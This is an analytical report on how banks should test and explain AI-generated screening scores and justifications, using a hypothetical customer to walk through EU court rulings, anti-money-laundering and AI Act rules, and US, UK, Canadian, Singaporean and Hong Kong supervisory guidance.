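In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a loan or a job and chose one from each pair, a task similar to decisions they make at work. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from an AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

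The biased tool showed a grade for each characteristic beside its overall grade, so participants could see that it was rewarding an applicant for being a man. The researchers also warned them that relying on the tool could lead them to discriminate. They still followed it as readily as other participants followed the fair tool. Without AI, participants favoured women. With the fair tool this preference disappeared, and with the biased tool they favoured men.

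When the tool graded one applicant clearly higher, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, even though most would have earned more by following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as aversion to algorithms. People overrode the fair tool partly to suit their own preferences, but the biased tool still shifted their decisions on average.

An honest justification may therefore not be enough in screening. A reviewer may read that a customer's nationality raised the score and approve the result anyway. In interviews, participants said they represented their employer's interests and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends such guidance, along with giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.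 A bank could go further and have a program stop any file whose reasons include a forbidden factor.

### Ways to improve a review

Banks can show the evidence before the score, so that the reviewer forms a view first. There is some indirect evidence that this helps. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which forcing people to think before relying on an AI reduced over-reliance, but also made them reject more correct advice. In Keller's case, the tool could withhold its score of 0.72 until the reviewer has recorded whether the documents report a charge or a conviction, how the case ended, and whether Keller is the person in the article. This takes longer, so a bank might reserve it for serious allegations and for a sample of discounted alerts.

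A small pilot by Warren and colleagues suggests that the wording of the task matters too. When the researchers asked people whether a claim was true and set no time limit, they often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then asked whether people would use the AI's verdict instead, because they wanted to study how people used the AI. A bank wants its reviewers to read the evidence, so "Did a court convict this customer?" is probably a better question for them than "Do you agree with the tool?"

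Putting the documents beside the justification also has some support, since people opened evidence far more often in the experiment that did this than in those that used links. The tasks and time limits differed, so the layout may explain only part of the gap. Showing contrary evidence is less well tested. In the pilot for *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, highlighting words that supported both possible answers led to less over-reliance than highlighting only those that supported the AI's answer. Highlighting both did not significantly improve overall accuracy in the main study, but Keller's reviewer still needs to see D2.

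A bank can't learn from these results how many errors its own reviewers miss, but it can find out by planting known errors in test files, which is how most of these experiments measured over-reliance. *ScientistCrew* is a useful model for making the planted errors realistic, although it tested automated auditors, not people. It stretched claims beyond their evidence, for instance by extending a result from one dataset to two, and left all the numbers unchanged so that simply comparing figures could not expose the error.

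A screening test should include files that report a charge as a conviction, files that leave out an acquittal, and files that describe a different person with the same name. The bank should report the detection rate for each kind of error separately, because detection in the FCA experiment ranged from 31% to 95% depending on the error and the explanation. If reviewers find 40 of 50 planted errors of one kind, the estimated detection rate is 80%, give or take 11 percentage points. Reviewers should not know which files are tests. At least a fifth of the advice was wrong in the maze, fact-checking and credit experiments, so their detection rates may overstate how often reviewers would catch errors from a tool that is nearly always right.

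## The explanation EU law gives the person screened

A busy reviewer may overlook the missing acquittal in Marta Keller's file, but Keller would notice it immediately. EU law gives people in her position several ways to find out why a firm turned them down and to dispute the reasons. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already does this for decisions that machines make alone, and from July 2027 a new anti-money-laundering rule will do it for due diligence decisions that involve AI.

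### A refused phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), concerns a customer known as CK. An Austrian phone operator refused her a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy.

Dun & Bradstreet told CK her score and added that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that she could not tell from this how the company had arrived at the score. The company provided nothing more, but the Vienna city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had done enough, so CK went to court again.

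The Administrative Court in Vienna suspected that the information Dun & Bradstreet had disclosed was wrong as well as insufficient. The disclosed score showed very good credit standing, but the refusal was based on an assessment that CK could not pay €10 a month. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, "equal weighting" might be a plausible explanation of a score that the phone company never used.

The court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that Dun & Bradstreet should hand over:

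- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that CK received for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. With all this, CK could have recalculated her own score and checked whether the company applied that formula to other people. The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required. It feared that without some way to verify an explanation, any company could give a false one and the right to an explanation would be worthless.

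### What a company must explain

Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Under Article 15, the person can then demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

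In February 2025, the CJEU ruled that a person subject to an automated decision is entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to reach the result. The judges reasoned that people can't properly use their right to contest such a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The person must be able to tell which of their personal data the company used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how the company used it. A company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

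The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because an ordinary person could not understand either. For profiling like Dun & Bradstreet's, it suggested telling the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. If the Vienna court confirms that the score the company disclosed differed from the assessment that led to the refusal, the company must also explain why.

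The words "actually applied" amount to a demand for causal reliance. They are hard to satisfy with a language model, because it has no formula that its operator could look up and put into plain words. If a bank copies the model's justification into a letter, it may repeat Dun & Bradstreet's mistake without knowing it. The Court's suggestion points to a better method, since a removal test measures how the result changes when the data change. Suppose the bank runs each version of Keller's file 20 times and obtains these invented averages:

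| Change to the file | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.72 |
| Remove the fraud story (D1 and D4) | 0.31 |
| Remove the acquittal (D2) | 0.72 |
| Add proof that the customer is not the person in D1 | 0.12 |

The bank could truthfully write: "Reports of a fraud charge in 2019 raised your score from 0.31 to 0.72. We had a notice of your acquittal, but it did not affect the score. Proof that you are not the person charged would lower it to 0.12." Keller could understand this and would know what to send. The second sentence should also prompt the bank to fix the tool before sending the letter. If the score had stayed at 0.70 without D1 and D4, the bank could not honestly give the fraud story as the reason.

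Such a letter may not always be enough. The judges left the national court to decide whether it would be enough for CK, and they were considering a credit score based on a few personal details. A screening model processes whole articles, and its score may depend on combinations of facts that testing one change at a time would miss.

The ruling also leaves part of the Vienna court's worry unresolved, because it requires companies to give a true explanation but gives customers no general right to the materials needed to check it. CK discovered the problem only because the phone company had refused her despite a good disclosed score. Keller would have no such clue, since "convicted of fraud" is consistent with a score of 0.72.

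### Trade secrets and other people's data

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that further disclosure would reveal a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied access to personal data when access would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion, because the person's right of access must be weighed against the company's interest in secrecy in each case. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

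The same procedure applies when an explanation contains other people's personal data, as the expert's list of scores would have done. This could easily happen in screening. For example, the register entry in Keller's file (D3) may belong to a different Marta Keller, who has her own right to privacy. The bank could tell the customer that it found an entry with a birth year that does not fit the person charged, without passing on the registered woman's address or business interests.

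For a language model, the secrets are likely to include the prompts, the scoring scale and the search settings. An authority that receives them can investigate much further than a customer can. For example, it could ask for repeated runs with documents removed and compare the results with the explanation. But a bank can only hand over what it has, so its contract needs to oblige the vendor to supply this material and to keep the version of the tool that made the decision.

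### When a score is already a decision

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, limits banks' frequent defence that an analyst makes the decision and the tool only advises. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how it had calculated her score, SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms but withheld the individual factors and their weights. It also said that its clients made the decisions.

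According to the German court that referred the case, however, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The CJEU ruled that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself the automated decision. Otherwise, SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

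A vendor that sells finished risk scores to banks is in a similar position to SCHUFA. The law firm Pinsent Masons considers the distinction between a decision and a mere recommendation commercially significant for credit agencies, and it discusses two ways an agency might keep its scores from counting as decisions. The agency could audit how its clients decide, which the firm thinks clients would be very unlikely to accept, or have its own staff review the scores, which might make the business unviable.

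If a bank runs the tool itself, the question becomes whether its analysts really make the decisions. A bank that refuses 97 of every 100 customers with scores above 0.7 looks a lot like SCHUFA's clients. That figure isn't conclusive, because the tool may be right about most of those customers. To test whether analysts are relying on the score, the bank could have some of them decide before they see it. If they accept 30 of every 100 such customers, the analysts who see the score are probably following it in many cases.

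### Due diligence decisions from July 2027

The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation (2024/1624) will replace much of this uncertainty for banks and the other firms it covers. The European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024) allows these firms to make decisions through automated processes or processes involving AI, on three conditions in paragraph 5:

- The system may process only data that the firm obtained under the regulation's rules on customer due diligence.
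- Certain decisions require "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that they are accurate and appropriate. These are decisions to enter into, refuse or maintain a business relationship, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, and to increase or decrease the due diligence on a customer.
- The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a report of suspicious activity.

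The paragraph appears to apply whether or not a person took part in the decision, since it does not contain the word "solely". Keller would therefore still have a right to an explanation if an analyst had signed the decision. She would also have that right if she kept her account but a score of 0.72 led the bank to investigate her more closely. Under the GDPR, she might first have to argue that the closer investigation affected her significantly.

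Article 76 does not define "explanation". It entitles the customer to an explanation of the decision "reached by" the firm, so a bank might argue that it owes only its analyst's reasons, not the tool's. That argument is weak if the analyst simply adopted the score. The CJEU's reasoning about CK, that people can't contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it, also applies to a right to challenge a due diligence decision. A court would probably expect the bank to give the real reasons, including the tool's contribution, but the rule does not apply until 10 July 2027 and no court has interpreted it.

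The first condition is a problem for models that judge well-known people from memory, because what a model learned in training did not come from the bank's due diligence. Lawyers can dispute whether a model "processes" such data when its memory influences a score. But if changing a minister's name, as in the renaming test described earlier, lowers the score, the bank will struggle to claim that it relied only on the file.

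"Meaningful" is also undefined, but the stated purpose helps to interpret it. To ensure that the decision about Keller is accurate, a reviewer must find out whether D1 reports a charge or a conviction and whether the person in it is Keller. To ensure that the decision is appropriate, the reviewer must also consider whether a charge that ended in acquittal justifies refusing her. The 72 seconds per customer in the DNA screening study would hardly be enough for either.

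### Whether clearing an alert counts

Article 76(5) does not mention alerts, and most cleared alerts change nothing for the customer. A bank could therefore treat discounting an alert as a preparatory step that needs no human intervention. Huyut leaves the legal question open but points out that if discounting an alert is a decision, a model that saves work by sending fewer alerts to people decides the rest without human intervention.

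The text gives some support for including discounts. The listed decisions include accepting a customer and reducing the checks on one, so the rule is also meant to prevent mistakes in the customer's favour. Suppose a sanctions alert is the last obstacle to opening an account, and the account opens automatically once the model discounts the alert. The discount then determines the outcome, just as SCHUFA's score did, and the bank has accepted a customer without the required human intervention.

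Routine rescreening is different because discounting an alert about an existing customer leaves the relationship as it was. Treating each discount as a fresh decision to maintain the relationship would read the text too broadly. A large bank may also receive thousands of these alerts when a sanctions list changes, and the cost of having a person examine every one would remove most of the benefit of automation. A bank could reasonably require a person to confirm any discount that leads directly to a new account and to review a sample of the rest.

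The June 2026 draft guidelines from the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) seem to accept that firms would close some monitoring results automatically. According to the law firm CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*, firms could do this only if the automated analysis found nothing suspicious or unusual and no other material sign of risk.

This condition would catch only some of the errors made by Huyut's models. Qwen's 17 contradictory discounts would violate it, because the model's assessments pointed to a match. The cases where DeepSeek misread dates would formally satisfy it, because the analysis had wrongly cleared the customer. The guidelines concern the monitoring of existing customers under Article 26, so they would not settle what counts as a decision under Article 76.

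The same draft would require firms to explain the role, functioning and outputs of their AI tools to the authorities. This could help auditors more than customers, because an authority can ask about a tool's behaviour across many files. The draft also warns that having advanced technology does not prove that monitoring works. Firms would have to document and validate changes to their analytical methods. AMLA (2026) has since closed the consultation, and CMS expected final guidelines in the last quarter of the year.

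Within two weeks of the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers to make its members aware of the right to information about credit scoring.

### When the bank has to stay silent

The right to an explanation conflicts with another anti-money-laundering rule. The European Union's *Article 73 Prohibition of disclosure* (2024) bars a bank from telling a customer that it is assessing, or has assessed, whether their transactions are suspicious, or that it has sent or will send information to the authorities. Such a warning could give a criminal time to move the money.

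In Keller's case, the two rules need not conflict. If the bank refuses her because of a news report and has no suspicion to report, it can tell her why. The case of Tomas Lind, the market trader whose cash deposits raised an alert, is harder. If the bank assesses his deposits, reports him and closes his account, an honest explanation of the closure would reveal the assessment.

The exception in Article 76(5) covers only explanations and challenges "in relation to a report". Closing an account is a separate decision, so on a narrow reading Lind could still demand the reasons for it. But the ban on disclosure applies while the bank is assessing the deposits, before any report exists, so the bank might be able to tell Lind only that it had closed the account after a review and how to challenge the decision.

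That answer is incomplete but true. Inventing an innocent reason, such as a missing address document, would be much worse, because Lind might waste weeks supplying the document and the bank would have given him a false account of its decision. But if every other customer receives a detailed explanation, a vague one may itself warn Lind that the bank has reported him. A bank could avoid this by sending everyone the same short text, but then Keller would lose the details she needs.

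The Court's solution for trade secrets might work here too. The bank would give its full reasons to an authority that can check them without informing the customer. Neither Article 73 nor Article 76(5) provides for this, so it would need another legal basis. Whatever the bank tells Lind, it should store its actual reasons with the letter so that an auditor can see what the letter left out and why.

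### Charges, convictions and old pages

The rule in Article 76 that best fits Keller's file concerns the data rather than the explanation. Banks may process information about criminal offences when it relates to money laundering, the crimes that generate the money, or terrorist financing. They must have procedures that distinguish allegations, investigations, proceedings and convictions, taking into account the presumption of innocence. The information must also come from reliable sources and be accurate and up to date.

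"Convicted of fraud [D1][D4]" violates nearly all of these conditions. It reports a charge as a conviction, relies partly on a blog, and is out of date because it omits the acquittal. Unlike the right to an explanation, these conditions apply without a customer's request, so an auditor can test them on any file that contains information about crime.

A bank that uses the four stages as labels in its tool should add a separate field for how the case ended, with the date. None of the four labels fits an acquittal, so the tool might otherwise label Keller's case "proceedings" and lose the outcome. With this field, the tool could also search again when a case has no known outcome.

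The regulation also requires firms to keep unredacted due diligence records for five years after the relationship ends or, for a rejected customer, after the refusal. A firm may store references instead of copies only if it can produce the information immediately and nobody can alter it. A web address does not meet that standard, so the bank needs to store the pages themselves, including pages such as D2 that the tool obtained during due diligence but did not cite.

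### Which screening tools the AI Act covers

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes its main duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists the uses that count. They include assessing people's creditworthiness, with an exception for systems used to detect financial fraud. As Chernakov and colleagues note, the Act does not explicitly list adverse media screening, although they advise caution because of its role in due diligence decisions. The classification depends on the use, so one tool could fall on both sides of the line:

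| Use of the tool | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether Keller may open a current account | Probably not | Annex III does not list anti-money-laundering checks |
| Assessing her for a loan | Yes | It evaluates her creditworthiness |
| Spotting fraudulent card payments | No | It detects financial fraud |
| Vetting her as a job applicant | Yes | Annex III lists recruitment |
| Checking her as a buyer of synthetic DNA | Probably not | Annex III does not list such checks |

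A lender should be careful about relying on the fraud exception. A tool that lowers Keller's credit score because of an old fraud charge is being used to judge whether to lend to her, not to detect fraud. Calling the tool preparatory doesn't exempt it, because a system used for a purpose listed in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people.

The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that, under draft guidance from the European Commission, the high-risk duties would apply to vendors of general-purpose agents unless they excluded high-risk uses consistently in their technical documents, marketing and contracts. For example, a vendor that excluded credit decisions in its contract but advertised them on its website would still be subject to those duties.

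High-risk systems must record events automatically, and the firms that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. Banks keep them as part of the records that financial services law requires. The Act specifies minimum contents only for the logs of certain biometric systems, which must include the input that led to a match. A credit tool's log could therefore meet the general requirement without containing the pages the model read, in which case an auditor could not use it to check whether those pages support the model's justification.

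The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. They must also be aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems. The experiments in the previous section suggest that this awareness will help little without evidence they can check quickly.

The Act also contains its own right to an explanation. The European Union's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) lets people ask a firm to explain a decision it based on a high-risk system's output, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The firm must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The European Union's *Recital 171* (2024), part of the Act's introductory text, refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output.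 The right can therefore still apply when a loan officer is involved, whereas that involvement might rule out the right under the GDPR.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. It will probably matter most for loans and jobs where a person made the final decision. For a refused bank account, Keller would rely on the GDPR and, from July 2027, on Article 76.

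White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. The law postponed the duties for systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Banks will therefore have to comply with Article 76 nearly five months before these duties begin.

It is less clear whether Article 86 already applies. It belongs to a different chapter of the Act, and the privacy think tank FPF (2026) notes that the Omnibus left the general starting date unchanged, except for provisions with their own dates. The right to an explanation may therefore have applied since 2 August 2026. A lender could argue that the right depends on the system being high-risk, and that the rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Until a court or the Commission settles this, a rejected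 borrower can cite both Article 86 and the GDPR at little risk.

### The four questions under each rule

None of these laws uses the report's four terms, so the table below is an interpretation.

| Rule | Source support | Causal reliance | Decision consistency | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR explanation and access | Partly: people can check and correct their data | Yes: the firm must explain what it actually applied | Partly: the firm must explain a mismatch like the one in CK's case | Partly: people can obtain their data even if the explanation omits it |
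| Article 76 on crime data | Yes: a charge is not a conviction | No | No | Partly: data must be up to date |
| Article 76 on automated decisions | Indirectly: a person must ensure accuracy | Probably: the customer can ask for the reasons | Yes: a person must ensure that the decision is appropriate | Indirectly: a decision that ignores an acquittal is hardly appropriate |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | Partly: the firm must explain the tool's role, but not each document's | Partly: the firm must give the main elements of the decision | No |

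Causal reliance has the firmest basis in case law but is the hardest for a customer to verify. Source support is easier to check, and an explicit rule will soon cover it for reports of crime. Completeness has the weakest protection. A bank could explain to Keller, clearly and truthfully, how D1 raised her score without mentioning that D2 was in the file.

She can get around this by asking for her data as well as an explanation. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can obtain a copy of the personal data a firm processes about them, subject to other people's rights and the limits on disclosure. The CJEU confirmed that this includes data the firm generated itself, such as CK's credit profile. The tool's justification is also a statement about Keller that the bank generated and stored. She could therefore obtain the sentence "high risk, convicted of fraud", along with D2, and ask the bank to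 correct the sentence. If the bank corrected it but kept the score at 0.72, she could then request an explanation of why removing a conviction had made no difference.

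## What supervisors outside the EU ask firms to show

An American bank that refused Marta Keller an account because of its own web search might not have to give her any reasons. Outside the EU, many of the rules that affect a screening justification serve the supervisor's examiner and the bank's internal validator, who tests models before and during their use. Both can ask for test results and logs that a customer would never see. But much of what they ask for comes from guidance, which a firm can depart from without breaking the law.

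### American model guidance that leaves out language models

From 2011, the main American text on checking models was SR 11-7, a letter in which the Federal Reserve asked banks to examine a model's design, monitor it in use and compare its results with what happened. The documentation had to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it worked. In a 2021 statement, the banking agencies explained how these principles applied to systems for anti-money-laundering compliance.

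Neither text is still in force. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced both with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2. A footnote describes generative and agentic AI as novel and rapidly evolving and excludes them from the guidance. The guidance also excludes fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A single screening tool can therefore be partly covered:

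| Part of the tool | Covered by the 2026 guidance? |
|---|---|
| A machine-learning model that scores transactions | Yes |
| A rule that compares two dates of birth | No, because it is a fixed rule |
| A language model that writes a score and a justification | No, because it is generative AI |

The guidance would not cover Keller's score of 0.72, even though it is a number, because a language model produced it. If a conventional model had produced the score and a language model had only explained it, a validator following the guidance would test the score and could ignore the explanation.

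For the models it covers, the guidance recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get changes made. When a model's theory is hard to evaluate, validators can use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. Banks should also validate products they buy, even if the vendor withholds the code. A generated justification would be weak evidence in any of these checks because it is one of the outputs being tested. The guidance is less demanding about documentation than SR 11-7 was. It states that adequate documentation helps with continuity and with tracking recommendations, but sets no standard for how much an outsider should be able to understand.

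Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can act if poor control of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

The footnote that excludes generative AI also tells banks to use their own risk management to decide what controls such tools need. According to American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, this leaves bankers to resolve many concerns about AI, especially agents, themselves. Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits*, a blog post of 3 December 2026, treats the exclusion as current and advises internal auditors to trace each excluded tool to the decisions it influences, the data it uses and the people responsible for it.

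### What American examiners may ask instead

In April, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, promised in *Model Risk Management* (2026) to join other regulators in asking the public how banks use AI, with generative and agentic tools among the topics. A consultation of this kind gathers opinions and imposes no rules, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By June, regulators were already asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

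On 4 November the OCC published a framework for its own examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). The framework covers ordinary AI systems. The OCC uses the term "super intelligence" because a recent executive order renamed artificial intelligence that way. In the framework, the OCC (2026) says that it applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out.

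The framework suggests grading a system mainly by the consequences of failure and how much authority it has, and less by how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts text. By the same reasoning, a tool that discounts sanctions alerts on its own should face stricter checks than one that writes notes for an analyst, even if both use the same model.

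According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explainability is one of several factors in that grading. The OCC recognises that a system's complexity and opacity can make an outcome harder to explain, and its framework has a component on documentation and auditability. The framework also distinguishes a person who approves each output before use from one who monitors the system and can intervene. But Morrison Foerster stresses that the framework creates no new expectations for banks. It typically uses the word "may", so an examiner can ask how a bank tests its AI system's justifications, but a bank with no such test has not broken a rule.

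NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports objections from Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. Better Markets argues that the guidance ignores the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. It wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. American law already requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, so the audits would add more than the guarantee, because applicants usually cannot tell whether the stated reasons are true.

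State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and in September 2026 their umbrella group published its own list of questions, documents and risk tiers for AI examinations (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

The binding US rules on money laundering contain little about explanations. The Bank Secrecy Act requires a bank to have a compliance programme and an independent audit function to test it. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) has been working in 2026 on new programme rules that put more weight on effectiveness, but these cannot remove the audit duty, because it is set by statute. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 directs the Treasury to set standards for how banks test their compliance technology.

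US banks must keep the documents behind a suspicious activity report for five years, but FinCEN and the banking agencies confirmed in October 2025 that banks don't have to document a decision against filing one. Decisions not to file, which most need a second look, may therefore be the least documented.

Under procedures that took effect in February 2026, OCC examiners can rely more heavily on a satisfactory independent test at banks with up to $30 billion in assets, according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Continues to Reform Community Bank Supervision and Examination*. The quality of that test therefore matters more. If the tester confirms only that every alert has a written reason, the examiner may not discover that some of those reasons are false.

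### Reasons for refusing credit

American law is much stricter about credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that rejects a consumer must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of their right to request them. "You did not reach our minimum score" is not specific enough. The official commentary says the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. This is close to the EU court's demand for the principles "actually applied", and both amount to requiring causal reliance.

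Suppose Keller applies for a loan and the lender copies the model's reason, "convicted of fraud", into its letter. If the model scored her as a convicted fraudster, the letter gives the real reason, although it is factually wrong, and Keller can reply that she was acquitted. If her nationality changed the score and the model added the fraud claim afterwards, the letter breaks the rule, and the lender has probably discriminated as well. The letter would read the same in both cases, so the lender has to rerun the file to find out which one applies before sending it.

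The commentary describes how a lender can select reasons from a conventional credit score. In one method, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and reports the factors where the applicant fell furthest short. A language model assigns no points to separate factors, so the lender would have to estimate each factor's effect by changing it and rerunning the application. The lender would also have to keep the results. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer application records for 25 months.

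Two circulars from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these duties to AI. Circular 2022-03 stated that a lender may not use a complex algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. Circular 2023-03 added that a lender may not tick the nearest item on the bureau's sample form when the real reason is different. The second circular still applied in April 2026, according to *AI Explainability Documentation* (2026) from the compliance blog RiskTemplate. The first circular's status is less certain. Both interpret existing law, so the duty in Regulation B would remain even if they were withdrawn.

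The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a firm that refuses someone because of a consumer report, such as a credit agency's file, to name the agency and tell the person that they can get a free copy and dispute errors. The agency must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible.

In *Cortez v. Trans Union* (2010), a federal appeals court applied this law to sanctions screening. The credit agency had added a sanctions alert to Sandra Cortez's report because her name resembled that of a listed woman 27 years younger. The court ruled that the alert was part of the consumer report, so the accuracy duty applied to it. A vendor that sells AI-written reports on people for credit or employment decisions could face the same duty.

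What an American firm owes Keller depends on what it refuses her and where it got the information:

| Refusal | What the firm owes Keller |
|---|---|
| A loan, because of the lender's own screening tool | The specific principal reasons, at least on request |
| A loan, because of a consumer report | The reasons, plus the agency's name and notice of her right to a copy and to dispute it |
| A bank account, because of a consumer report | The agency's name and the same notice, but no statement of reasons |
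| A bank account, because of the bank's own web search | Nothing under either law |

The last row describes adverse media screening as many banks do it. Keller might never learn that the bank had found D1.

### Britain, Canada, Singapore and Hong Kong

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general ban on fully automated decisions inherited from the GDPR. Since February 2026, firms can generally let a machine make a significant decision about someone if they give the person information about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and offer human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as religious beliefs and political opinions. A file on a politician will almost always contain political opinions, so a bank should be careful about automating decisions about politicians.

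These safeguards apply only if no person was meaningfully involved. In judging this, firms must consider how far profiling determined the decision, which makes it harder under the Act to claim that an analyst who merely approves scores was meaningfully involved. The judgment in CK's case does not bind British courts, though they may take it into account. A British bank therefore has more room to argue about how detailed its explanation must be, but an invented reason would hardly count as information about the decision.

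British model-risk guidance can cover language models that write justifications, while American guidance excludes them. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, has applied its model-risk principles since May 2024 to banks that use internal models to calculate their capital. Its definition of a model includes systems with qualitative outputs, so it can cover one that writes text. Canada's supervisor has included AI in its model-risk guideline, which takes effect in May 2027. In *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, Friesen (2026) reported in July that banks and insurers had less than a year to prepare to show how their AI makes decisions. A bank that operates in all three countries may have to validate the same justification writer under British and Canadian guidance but not under American guidance.

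A binding anti-money-laundering notice from the Monetary Authority of Singapore requires banks to screen customers and to document both the results and their assessment of them. A generated justification could satisfy the wording of that duty, at least if the bank adopts it as its own assessment. In November 2025 the authority also proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, covering generative AI and agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI, grade each use by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it, and apply controls for testing, explainability and human oversight in proportion to that grade.

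The consultation closed at the end of January 2026, and the authority proposed a 12-month transition after the final version. On that timetable, firms would not have to meet the guidelines in full before 2027. Breaking a guideline is not an offence in Singapore, but the authority can count it against a firm when assessing its risk.

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority has encouraged banks to use AI to monitor for suspicious activity. In September 2024 it asked banks that had not adopted it to study whether they could and to plan accordingly. In its general AI principles, from 2019, the Authority asks for explainability in proportion to an application's importance and rules out a "black-box excuse". It also asks for audit logs and documentation that allow someone to investigate an outcome later. For Keller's file, the logs matter more than the written justification, because an investigator cannot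 reconstruct what happened from the words "convicted of fraud".

### The banks' own standard

The Wolfsberg Group's guidance on negative news (its term for adverse media) has no legal force, but in some respects it goes further than American law. It calls for a recorded reason for every alert decision, and it suggests checking whether a system can reproduce its screening events, its settings and the logic that generated a match. A tool that stores only its final text would fail that check.

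The guidance separates quality control, before a decision is final, from quality assurance afterwards. Banks should test discounted alerts for missed matches and, where they have the resources, choose the sample size statistically. But the guidance was written for search filters and human investigators. Its criteria are whether staff reached a logical decision and recorded why, and it has no test for whether a machine's written reasons match the actual basis for its decision. A generated justification could therefore meet the recording standard while being unfaithful.

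The group's 2022 principles on AI and machine learning are broader. They call for a legitimate purpose, proportionate use, technical expertise, accountability and openness. But openness has limits, since a bank should not reveal a confidential report or help criminals evade its controls. This is a sensible reason to give customers less detail than supervisors, but it does not justify withholding any of the record from supervisors.

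The table compares these rules by who can demand something and whether the tool's own text would be enough.

| Rule | Force | Who can demand something | What the firm must record or provide | Would a generated justification be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US model-risk guidance, 2026 | Guidance | Internal validator | Inventory, validation and monitoring results | No, and the guidance excludes the model that wrote it |
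| OCC examiner framework | Guidance for examiners | Examiner | Nothing mandatory; examiners may look at purpose, controls and tests | Not by itself |
| Bank Secrecy Act | Law | Examiner | A tested programme and the documents behind suspicious activity reports | No, the documents are needed too |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Law | Credit applicant | Specific reasons and application records | Only if its reasons are the real ones |
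| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Law | Person refused because of a consumer report | A notice with fixed contents | No |
| UK data protection law | Law | Person subject to a significant automated decision | Information, human intervention and a way to contest | Only if accurate, and alongside the other safeguards |
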